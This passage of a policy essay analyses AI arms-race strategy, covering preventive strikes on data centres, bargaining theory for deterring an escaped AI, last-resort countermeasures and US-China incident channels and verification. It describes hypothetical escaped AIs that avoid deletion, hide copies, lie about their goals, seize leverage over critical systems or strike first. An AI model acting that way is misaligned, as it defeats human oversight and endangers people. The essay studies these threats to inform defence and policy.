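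Some people close to government want to prepare for attacks. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security, urged American agencies to work out what they would need to know to justify strikes on Chinese data centres. The strikes would be meant to stop China from reaching AGI first, possibly before it had built anything. His proposal follows part of MAIM's logic, but it aims to protect an American lead, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted both sides to remain vulnerable. The proposal could give China a reason to hide its projects.

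In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. This shows that a state may be willing to attack data centres in wartime, but it is weak evidence that a state would start a war over what a data centre might produce.

Abecassis asks why states have not already gone beyond export controls to sabotage if the stakes are as high as MAIM assumes. One answer is that their leaders don't believe the stakes are that high. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines what might tempt a state to go to war over AGI. The risk depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. Jack Clark of Anthropic writes in his newsletter, Import AI, that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack, though keeping them ignorant sounds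 crazy. Their ignorance would also be a poor basis for safety, because a single breakthrough could end it at the worst moment.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of the hype around military AI. Mazarr takes the danger more seriously but expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no single moment would justify a war. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and that each invest in resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the American AI industry harder to disrupt, drawing on how the superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry.

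These proposals reverse MAIM's advice to leave data centres exposed. Other states would find it harder to stop a system that escaped its owner's control in a hardened data centre, so the owner would need a reliable way to shut it down from within. Mazarr's broader measures avoid this problem. Better-protected power grids, stronger cybersecurity and practice at working through disruptions would limit the damage from an escaped AI as well as from a hostile state, and nobody would have to decide when to strike. These measures would probably not be enough against the kind of superintelligence Hendrycks and his co-authors fear, so the choice between the two approaches depends heavily on whether AI advances in steps or in a sudden jump.

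## Whether an escaped AI could itself be deterred

Threats of sabotage target governments, which can slow or stop a project. After an escape, the government that owned the AI may be unable to stop it, so anyone who wants to prevent further attacks would have to deter the AI itself.

An escaped AI could be deterred only if it valued something and people had a way to harm what it valued. It would also have to believe that people would hold back if it complied, and the two sides would need a way to communicate.

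Schelling's unmanned vehicle can't be deterred because it values nothing. An AI that plans ahead could be deterrable even if it has no feelings. Rendall and colleagues cite the common argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, more resources and a better chance of survival. An escaped AI might therefore try to avoid deletion whatever its goal, because a deleted system can't finish what it started. People could then threaten its computers or electricity supply. The argument is weaker for a system that has nearly finished, since a threat to delete it tomorrow means little if it needs only one more hour.

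Communication is probably the easiest part of deterrence, because AI models already hold conversations. The AI might start negotiations itself. Rendall and colleagues suggest it could seek bargaining leverage by breaking into critical systems or stealing sensitive information.

### Why a bargain normally exists

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers a possible war between humans and AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as we are. The AI side might be a single agent, a swarm of copies or an organised government of AIs.

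Goldstein borrows his model from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), an earlier work by the political scientist who doubts that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Fearon starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides want. Suppose two parties are disputing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if side A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides cA and cB as shares of the prize, both prefer peace when A's share is between

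p − cA and p + cB.

(Goldstein's printed formula for the upper limit contains a slip. At even odds it would leave no room for a bargain.)

People and an AI might fight over computing power, electricity or control of networks. War could destroy much of the AI's hardware, kill people and damage their infrastructure, so both sides could gain by dividing what they want instead. Conflicting goals would therefore lead to war only if something also prevented such a deal.

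### When the two sides disagree about who would win

If each side in the $100 dispute thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning, each values fighting at $55, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much.

Goldstein expects it to be unusually hard to judge who would win a war between people and AI. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of victory. There has been no such war to learn from, and biological weapons may not harm software. An AI may also behave in ways it never did in testing. These difficulties could leave both sides equally unsure without making them disagree about who would win. But they may still disagree, because the AI may analyse the evidence differently and people who think of AI as a docile tool may take their own victory for granted.

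The AI could try to correct them, but each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. Proving that strength may also reduce it. Before its 1904 war with Russia, Fearon writes, Japan knew that its forces were better than the Russians believed, but explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. An AI that had found a flaw in a power grid's software would face the same problem, because engineers would fix the flaw once they knew about it.

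Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information should agree on the odds of winning a war. Goldstein assumes that both sides act more or less rationally, but the overconfidence he describes in people is a mistake. That overconfidence may still be the more likely cause of a war, and better information might correct it.

### When one side expects to grow weaker

War can also break out when both sides know the odds, if those odds are changing and the side gaining strength can't commit to honouring a deal later.

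Suppose people and an AI are disputing resources worth 10 a year for ten years, and a war would cost each side 20. Each would have an even chance of winning this year, but from next year people would have only one chance in ten. Fighting now is worth

0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30

to them. If they wait, fighting next year is worth

0.1 × 90 − 20 = −11,

so the AI could take everything from then on and they would be better off not resisting. The most it can give them before that is this year's 10, so they fight now.

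Both sides would do better if the AI gave people 4 a year for the whole ten years. People would get 40 and the AI 60, whereas fighting now is worth only 30 to each. The AI can promise this, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon stresses that the weakening side fights because of the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. An AI that foresaw people fighting for this reason might strike first.

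The speed of the change matters a great deal. If people's chances of winning fell gradually from 50 to 10 percent, by four percentage points a year over ten years, fighting in the second year would be worth about 21 to them, and the AI could keep the peace by giving them about 9 of the first year's 10. It could keep the peace this way every year. Goldstein worries about AI because its abilities sometimes jump suddenly during development, and because AI systems that improve other AI systems could speed up that development.

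Some deals would themselves shift the balance of power. In a bargain over an off-switch, keeping a working one would let people shut the AI down whenever they chose, while removing it would make the AI much harder to stop. Fearon describes a similar problem with strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, which gives whoever holds it an advantage in the next dispute. But he also notes that a rising state may gain by limiting its own strength if that spares it an attack. An AI might accept a cap on its computing power for the same reason. The two sides could adjust a cap in small steps, which is hard to do with an off-switch, but people would have to check that no hidden copies were running elsewhere.

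### The fear of being struck first

People may be able to stop an AI only before it becomes superintelligent, and the AI may know this. Rendall and colleagues call this a security dilemma. People fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI expects them to try to shut it down, so both might have reason to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

In the $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first wins 80 percent of the time. Attacking is then worth $60 to each side, so any split leaves at least one side tempted to attack. Under Fearon's formula, no stable deal exists when the attacker's advantage (here 60 percentage points, the gap between 80 and 20 percent) exceeds the combined costs of war, which are 40 percent of the prize.

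Fearon doubts that this alone often causes wars between states. He also thinks two states could usually resolve it by talking if both wanted peace and each worried only about the other's fear. Talking would probably help less between an AI and people, because an AI that planned to attack would claim to be peaceful, and so would people who planned to delete it.

People would be under more pressure to act quickly than the AI would, though, because they would expect their position to get worse. An AI that is growing stronger has reason to stay hidden and wait, unless it expects people to find it soon. If it has copies in many places, it can also survive an attack, much as missile submarines can, so it has less need to strike first.

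### Goldstein's remedies

Some of Goldstein's proposals follow directly from the causes of war he describes. Governments could measure AI abilities better, run war games and fund research into how models work. They could also limit how fast AI improves and stop AI systems from improving one another.

Other proposals are meant to keep a war limited if one starts. Goldstein compares the choice between limited and total war to the trust dilemma. With his illustrative payoffs, each side should hold back only if it is more than 50 percent sure that the other will. Human enemies can often rely on shared limits, such as sparing each other's cities, because each side has cities to lose. But an AI may have no civilians or territory, and its data centres may be in human cities.

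Goldstein therefore suggests giving the AI things that correspond to what people want to protect. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1955 that nuclear powers publish price lists for the destruction of cities. Goldstein's version would match each human city with a group of the AI's computers. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, property rights so that they could gain from trade, and a place in democratic institutions.

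Granting an AI land, money or votes would give it something to lose, which deterrence requires. But these are also sources of power, so granting them could speed up the shift in power that makes people want to fight. Goldstein also proposes building AI systems in many different ways, to make it harder for them to combine against people. That could also leave nobody able to make a deal on behalf of them all. The more modest proposals, to measure AI better and slow its growth, don't have these drawbacks. But slowing its growth would require agreement between rival states, and none of these proposals could be adopted quickly enough after an escape.

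### Copies, unknown goals and the promise to hold back

A threat of deletion is hard to carry out against software that can copy itself. According to Vox, stopping a rogue AI might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. If an AI had 20 hidden copies and investigators had an independent 90 percent chance of finding each one, their chance of finding all 20 would be only about 12 percent.

People could still punish an escaped AI without shutting down every copy. Each copy needs a computer and electricity, so an AI that wanted to do a great deal of work would lose something if people disconnected half of its machines. Whether that loss would be enough to change its behaviour depends on what the AI wants.

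People may not know what an escaped AI wants. In the RAND exercises about attacks by uncontrolled AI agents, participants learned that the agents were acting "without known motives". The general argument about survival and resources suggests that most AIs would want to survive and keep their resources, but it doesn't show how much a particular AI would give up to do so. The AI could also lie about its goals to get a better offer.

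The hardest part of deterring an escaped AI may be convincing it that people will spare it if it surrenders. By the earlier calculation about assurance, an AI has little reason to surrender if it thinks people are almost as likely to delete it afterwards as they are if it keeps fighting. Developers normally shut down a system that has attacked someone, as OpenAI did in July 2026, and an AI that surrendered would be easier to delete. Even if one government sincerely promised to spare the AI, another government or the company that built it might delete it anyway.

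### What the last resorts would cost

Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) deliberately leaves out ways to "deter, coerce, or persuade" a rogue AI, though he thinks they are probably critical to any overall strategy. He instead examines three last resorts: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and an AI that hunts the rogue one. The United States could use any of these on its own against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the American government. All three would do great harm to the societies that used them.

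The electromagnetic pulse would also disable electronics that people need to fight the AI. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 nuclear explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The damage to the AI is uncertain, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse and the AI might recover from backups.

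Shutting down the internet would severely disrupt essential services, and the network has so many alternative routes that the shutdown would probably be incomplete. The hunter AI would do less damage if it worked, but people might lose control of it too. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on preventing a crisis.

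These costs also weaken people's bargaining position. In the $100 example, if fighting at even odds cost people $60 instead of $20, it would be worth −$10 to them, and they would accept almost any offer. An AI that understood this might doubt that people would ever use such measures, unless it had left them with nothing to lose.

### Weak systems and far stronger ones

States could probably contain a weak escaped system without deterring it. They could isolate the affected networks or cut power to particular data centres. Neither step would require them to know the system's goals or promise it anything. Vermeer sets these local measures aside because he is concerned with the worst cases.

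A superintelligent system might not need to bargain. Goldstein compares its position to that of people who step on anthills, and says that models of strategic conflict don't apply to such unequal opponents. In Fearon's model, a deal is still possible. If the AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and would lose almost nothing by fighting, it would accept a split that left people with about 1 percent. That share might not be enough for them to survive on, and nothing would stop the AI from taking it later.

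Making attacks fail might work better than threatening to punish them, because it doesn't require knowing the AI's goals or making promises. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure even against a superintelligence. But the defences would have to withstand methods of attack that nobody has thought of yet, so they seem much more likely to stop a weaker system.

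Deterrence is most plausible between these extremes, when a system is too strong to switch off easily but still has something to fear. That stage could be short if AI improves quickly, leaving people little time to work out an offer. They could prepare one in advance, for example by promising to store, rather than delete, any system that surrenders. The promise would be more credible if people had already kept it with earlier systems.

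## What rivals can agree on when an escape would harm both

Governments that would have to deal with an escaped AI need to make most of their arrangements with each other before the escape, just as any offer to the AI has to be ready by then. Rivals usually avoid helping each other because what strengthens one threatens the other, but a danger to both is an exception. If a Chinese AI might escape and shut down American hospitals, the United States benefits when Chinese engineers get better at containing it, however hostile the two governments are otherwise.

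Such help need not weaken deterrence, as the earlier arithmetic of assurance shows. Preventing accidents lowers q, the chance that the harm reaches an opponent who doesn't attack. If the threatened harm C is 100 and the chance p that it follows an attack is 50 percent, cutting q from 10 percent to 2 percent raises the strength of the threat, (p − q) × C, from 40 to 48. Only a state that uses the risk of accidents to frighten its rival, as in brinkmanship, would lose anything.

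### What the superpowers exchanged

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so each leader had a written text to study. Both sides used commercially available encoding machines, so neither had to reveal its secret ones.

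The hotline gave each side a quick way to explain itself without giving up any missiles. On 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the area to investigate. He could have lied, but Soviet forces would soon have found out, and Moscow would have had little reason to believe his next message.

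In a further agreement in September 1971, the superpowers promised to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of their nuclear weapons. Each had to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, and to try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. Each also had to report planned missile launches beyond its territory in the other's direction, and any unidentified objects on its warning screens that created a risk of war. The agreement didn't restrict deliberate retaliation, so it didn't weaken the threat that deterrence relies on.

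The agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of nuclear incidents had no inspections, and each government judged for itself which incidents were serious enough to report. After NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 became public, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger. The duty to notify was weak if a government could still be left to learn about the other's incidents from the newspapers.

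The United States also let the Soviet Union learn about the coded locks on its weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear. He explained the principle but kept the circuits and codes secret. Knowing that a weapon has a lock doesn't help an enemy open or jam it, and a lock on a Soviet missile protected Americans from a Soviet officer acting alone. The Soviet Union later had coded locks too, though it is hard to say how much the American example contributed.

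### What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to reveal anything or give up a weapon, and human leaders could still order retaliation, so deterrence was unaffected. Shanahan calls the understanding nonbinding and notes that American officials had drafted similar language for an international declaration on military AI but omitted it from the published version. The Lima statement covers only what governments choose to delegate, so it does not address an AI that acts without permission.

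Donald Trump and Xi Jinping came closer to addressing the problem of escape in September 2026. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both but described the subject as AI rather than superintelligence, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides were discussing uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

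The United States and China left the details of their channel for AI alerts for later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (17 November 2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

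Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent afterwards described an understanding against autonomous AI in major military actions, which is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

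The dialogue had begun in September, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November. It is unclear whether that round took place, and no result is known. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Telling a rival that an AI has escaped

A duty to notify each other of escapes would be the easiest bargain to reach, because neither side would have to slow down. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by an account linked to Chinese state television, says the two sides need to settle which escapes to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen to a government that fails to report. The 1971 agreement set no penalty for failing to report.

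The victim would have to verify that the AI had escaped and that nobody had ordered the attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, doubts that either government currently has a way to convince the other of this. In the power-grid example, the builder's denial hardly changed the victim's 80 percent confidence that the attack was deliberate. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is better evidence. Suppose builders send one after 80 percent of escapes but only 5 percent of deliberate attacks. The warning would lower the victim's confidence that the attack was deliberate from 80 percent to 20 percent.

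A dishonest government would gain by ordering an attack and reporting it as an escape. If attackers sent false warnings after 40 percent of deliberate attacks, a victim who received a warning would be 67 percent sure that the attack was deliberate. A warning therefore needs to include information an attacker would hate to reveal, such as the addresses the AI is using, a way to detect its copies and the weaknesses it exploits. An honest government would also most like to keep this information secret, because a rival could exploit the same weaknesses, or learn from other governments' escapes without reporting its own.

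Reporting an escape also reveals weakness, because the government admits that it may not be able to rely on its own cyber forces. A rival that already fears superintelligence might respond to the report by bombing the data centre. The Soviet government stayed silent after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. The silence probably did it more damage than an early admission would have, and within months governments had negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. An escaped AI may not leave a trace as clear as fallout, so a government might reasonably hope to keep the escape secret.

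Governments would expose themselves less if their duty to warn were narrow. The superpowers' 1971 agreement did not require them to report every bomb dropped by accident, and an AI agreement could cover only systems that have reached, or may soon reach, networks abroad. In return, the government receiving the warning could promise not to attack while the owner was trying to contain the system. Nobody could enforce that promise, but a government that broke it would probably never get another warning.

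An owner can't warn others about an escape it hasn't noticed. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, so no government could have sent a warning in time. Governments would also need to require companies to report escapes to them quickly. The channel might be more useful to the victim, who could describe what it sees and ask whether the system belongs to the other side.

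A hotline also helps only if both sides answer it. Beijing suspended one with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that they made little use of it. In February 2023, American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that Beijing said had drifted off course by accident, and the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The incident resembled an AI escape on a small scale, since China said it had lost control of the balloon and the United States did not believe it.

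Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the United States and China should get into the habit of talking before they need the channel. Their armed forces have started to build that habit. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Routine tests would help keep an AI channel open, as would a rule against either side closing it in diplomatic protest.

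### Sharing safety methods

Rivals could also share ways of testing, monitoring and containing AI systems. Bessent expected the November talks to include an exchange of "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had been less willing in September. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

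An agreement to share methods for preventing an escape requires little verification. Engineers who receive a method can test whether it works and look for hidden flaws. The side that shared it can't easily check whether the other side uses it, but loses little if the other side doesn't.

Sharing safety methods is riskier with AI than with nuclear weapons. A coded lock keeps a bomb from going off without permission and doesn't make the explosion any larger, but methods for controlling AI often make it more useful as well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model on the ratings. This method came partly out of safety research and helped make chatbots good enough to sell. A rival that took such methods and offered nothing in return would get a better product and more time to race.

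Suppose China has a 30 percent chance of finishing superintelligence first, and its system would then have a 20 percent chance of escaping. American leaders count an escape as a loss of 1,000 and a Chinese victory without an escape as a loss of 300. Leaving aside the risk from America's own system, they can expect to lose

0.3 × (0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 300) = 132.

A shared method that cut the chance of escape to 15 percent would lower the expected loss to about 122. But if the method also sped up Chinese work and raised China's chance of finishing first to 35 percent, the expected loss would rise to about 142. Sharing stops being worthwhile once China's chance passes about 33 percent. Leaders who thought a Chinese victory was as bad as an escape would gain nothing from making the Chinese system safer.

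Better safety could also make a race more tempting. In the earlier payoff tables, cutting the chance of escape from 20 percent to 5 percent turned a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. A method that reduced the risk that far would make a race less deadly, but it would also make an agreement not to race harder to keep.

Governments can avoid much of this by choosing carefully what to share. Methods for detecting an agent that has left its sandbox or isolating an infected network do little to make a model more capable. Testers can explain how they build a test for dangerous abilities without sharing the questions. The questions would show the other side how to build those abilities and let its developers train models to pass the test.

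The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied when states share nuclear safety technology with rivals. He finds that simple devices are easier to share than complex ones, which may require engineers from both countries to work together. McNaughton could convey the idea of a lock in a speech. But a monitoring system designed around one company's models may be of little use to another company without help from its builders, and the two companies would probably learn a good deal about each other's models by working together.

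### Limiting development

An agreement to limit AI development would do the most to prevent an escape, but would also be by far the hardest to reach. Inspectors would have to verify that nobody was training a system above an agreed size, including in secret military programmes. Their inspections might reveal where a country keeps its computers and what it uses them for. A country that cheated could gain a decisive military advantage, if superintelligence confers one.

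Katzke and Futerman think states could verify such an agreement. A project to build superintelligence would probably need huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide from satellites and spies. They also think imperfect checks would be enough, because they see the race as a trust dilemma.

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit described how inspections might work. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would collect the records from a random sample of chips and compare them with the developer's account of the training, repeating small parts of the training where necessary. They could do this on computers that both sides trusted, so the model would not have to leave the developer's control. If a forbidden project used 1 percent of the declared chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance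 of including at least one of the project's chips.

Undeclared chips would not be in the sample. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that, before the latest American restrictions, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected China to rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power from data centres abroad by the end of 2027 and to get another 7 percent from smuggled chips. The owners of foreign data centres could be asked to declare their customers, but smuggled chips are deliberately hidden. To work out how many chips were missing, inspectors would need records from the very few chip factories.

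Better algorithms are a more serious difficulty, because they reduce the number of chips a project needs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power required to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If a limit allowed one tenth of the computing power that superintelligence would need today, and that requirement halved every eight months, developers could build superintelligence within the limit after about 27 months. With halving times of five to 14 months, it would take from about 17 months to nearly four years.

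Governments could keep lowering the limit, but it would eventually restrict ordinary uses of AI too. Limits on hardware should also slow the discovery of better algorithms, since researchers test new ideas by training models on many chips. Nobody knows by how much, and AI systems that do research could speed that discovery up again. Limits on chips are therefore best seen as a way to gain a few years, which would be very valuable if researchers used the time to make AI easier to control.

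The earlier payoff tables suggest how good inspections must be. With a 20 percent chance of escape, neither side had a reason to race alone, so neither would cheat even without inspections. But a leader might cheat if he thinks the chance is only 5 percent and expects to gain 5. If the other side caught him in time and rejoined the race, he would lose 4.5. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile for him if the chance of being caught in time exceeds about 53 percent. This supports Katzke and Futerman, though the required chance rises with the value of winning, and catching him after he has finished doesn't help.

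American officials who fear cheating have a strong precedent in the Soviet Union, which joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years. The convention had no inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces was easier to verify because inspectors could count missiles at factories and bases. Inspectors could count chips in much the same way, but algorithms are even easier to hide than pathogens.

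Chinese officials have their own reasons to distrust Washington. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and its Chinese counterpart said this violated the two leaders' understandings. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says keeping the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official in Beijing could easily conclude that any limit Washington proposed would also be meant to preserve that lead.

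Trump made the reverse accusation in September, when he told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress" because America is ahead. Either suspicion could be right, depending on the terms. The United States would keep its lead if both countries froze development, but if both accepted the same upper limit, it would reach that limit first and have to wait while China caught up. A workable agreement would have to fall between the two, and might need to offer China more access to chips in return for inspections.

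Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The same confidence makes a limit that applies equally to both countries look like an American concession. If Chinese developers caught up, the United States would give up less by accepting such a limit, but its leaders might also be more afraid to stop.
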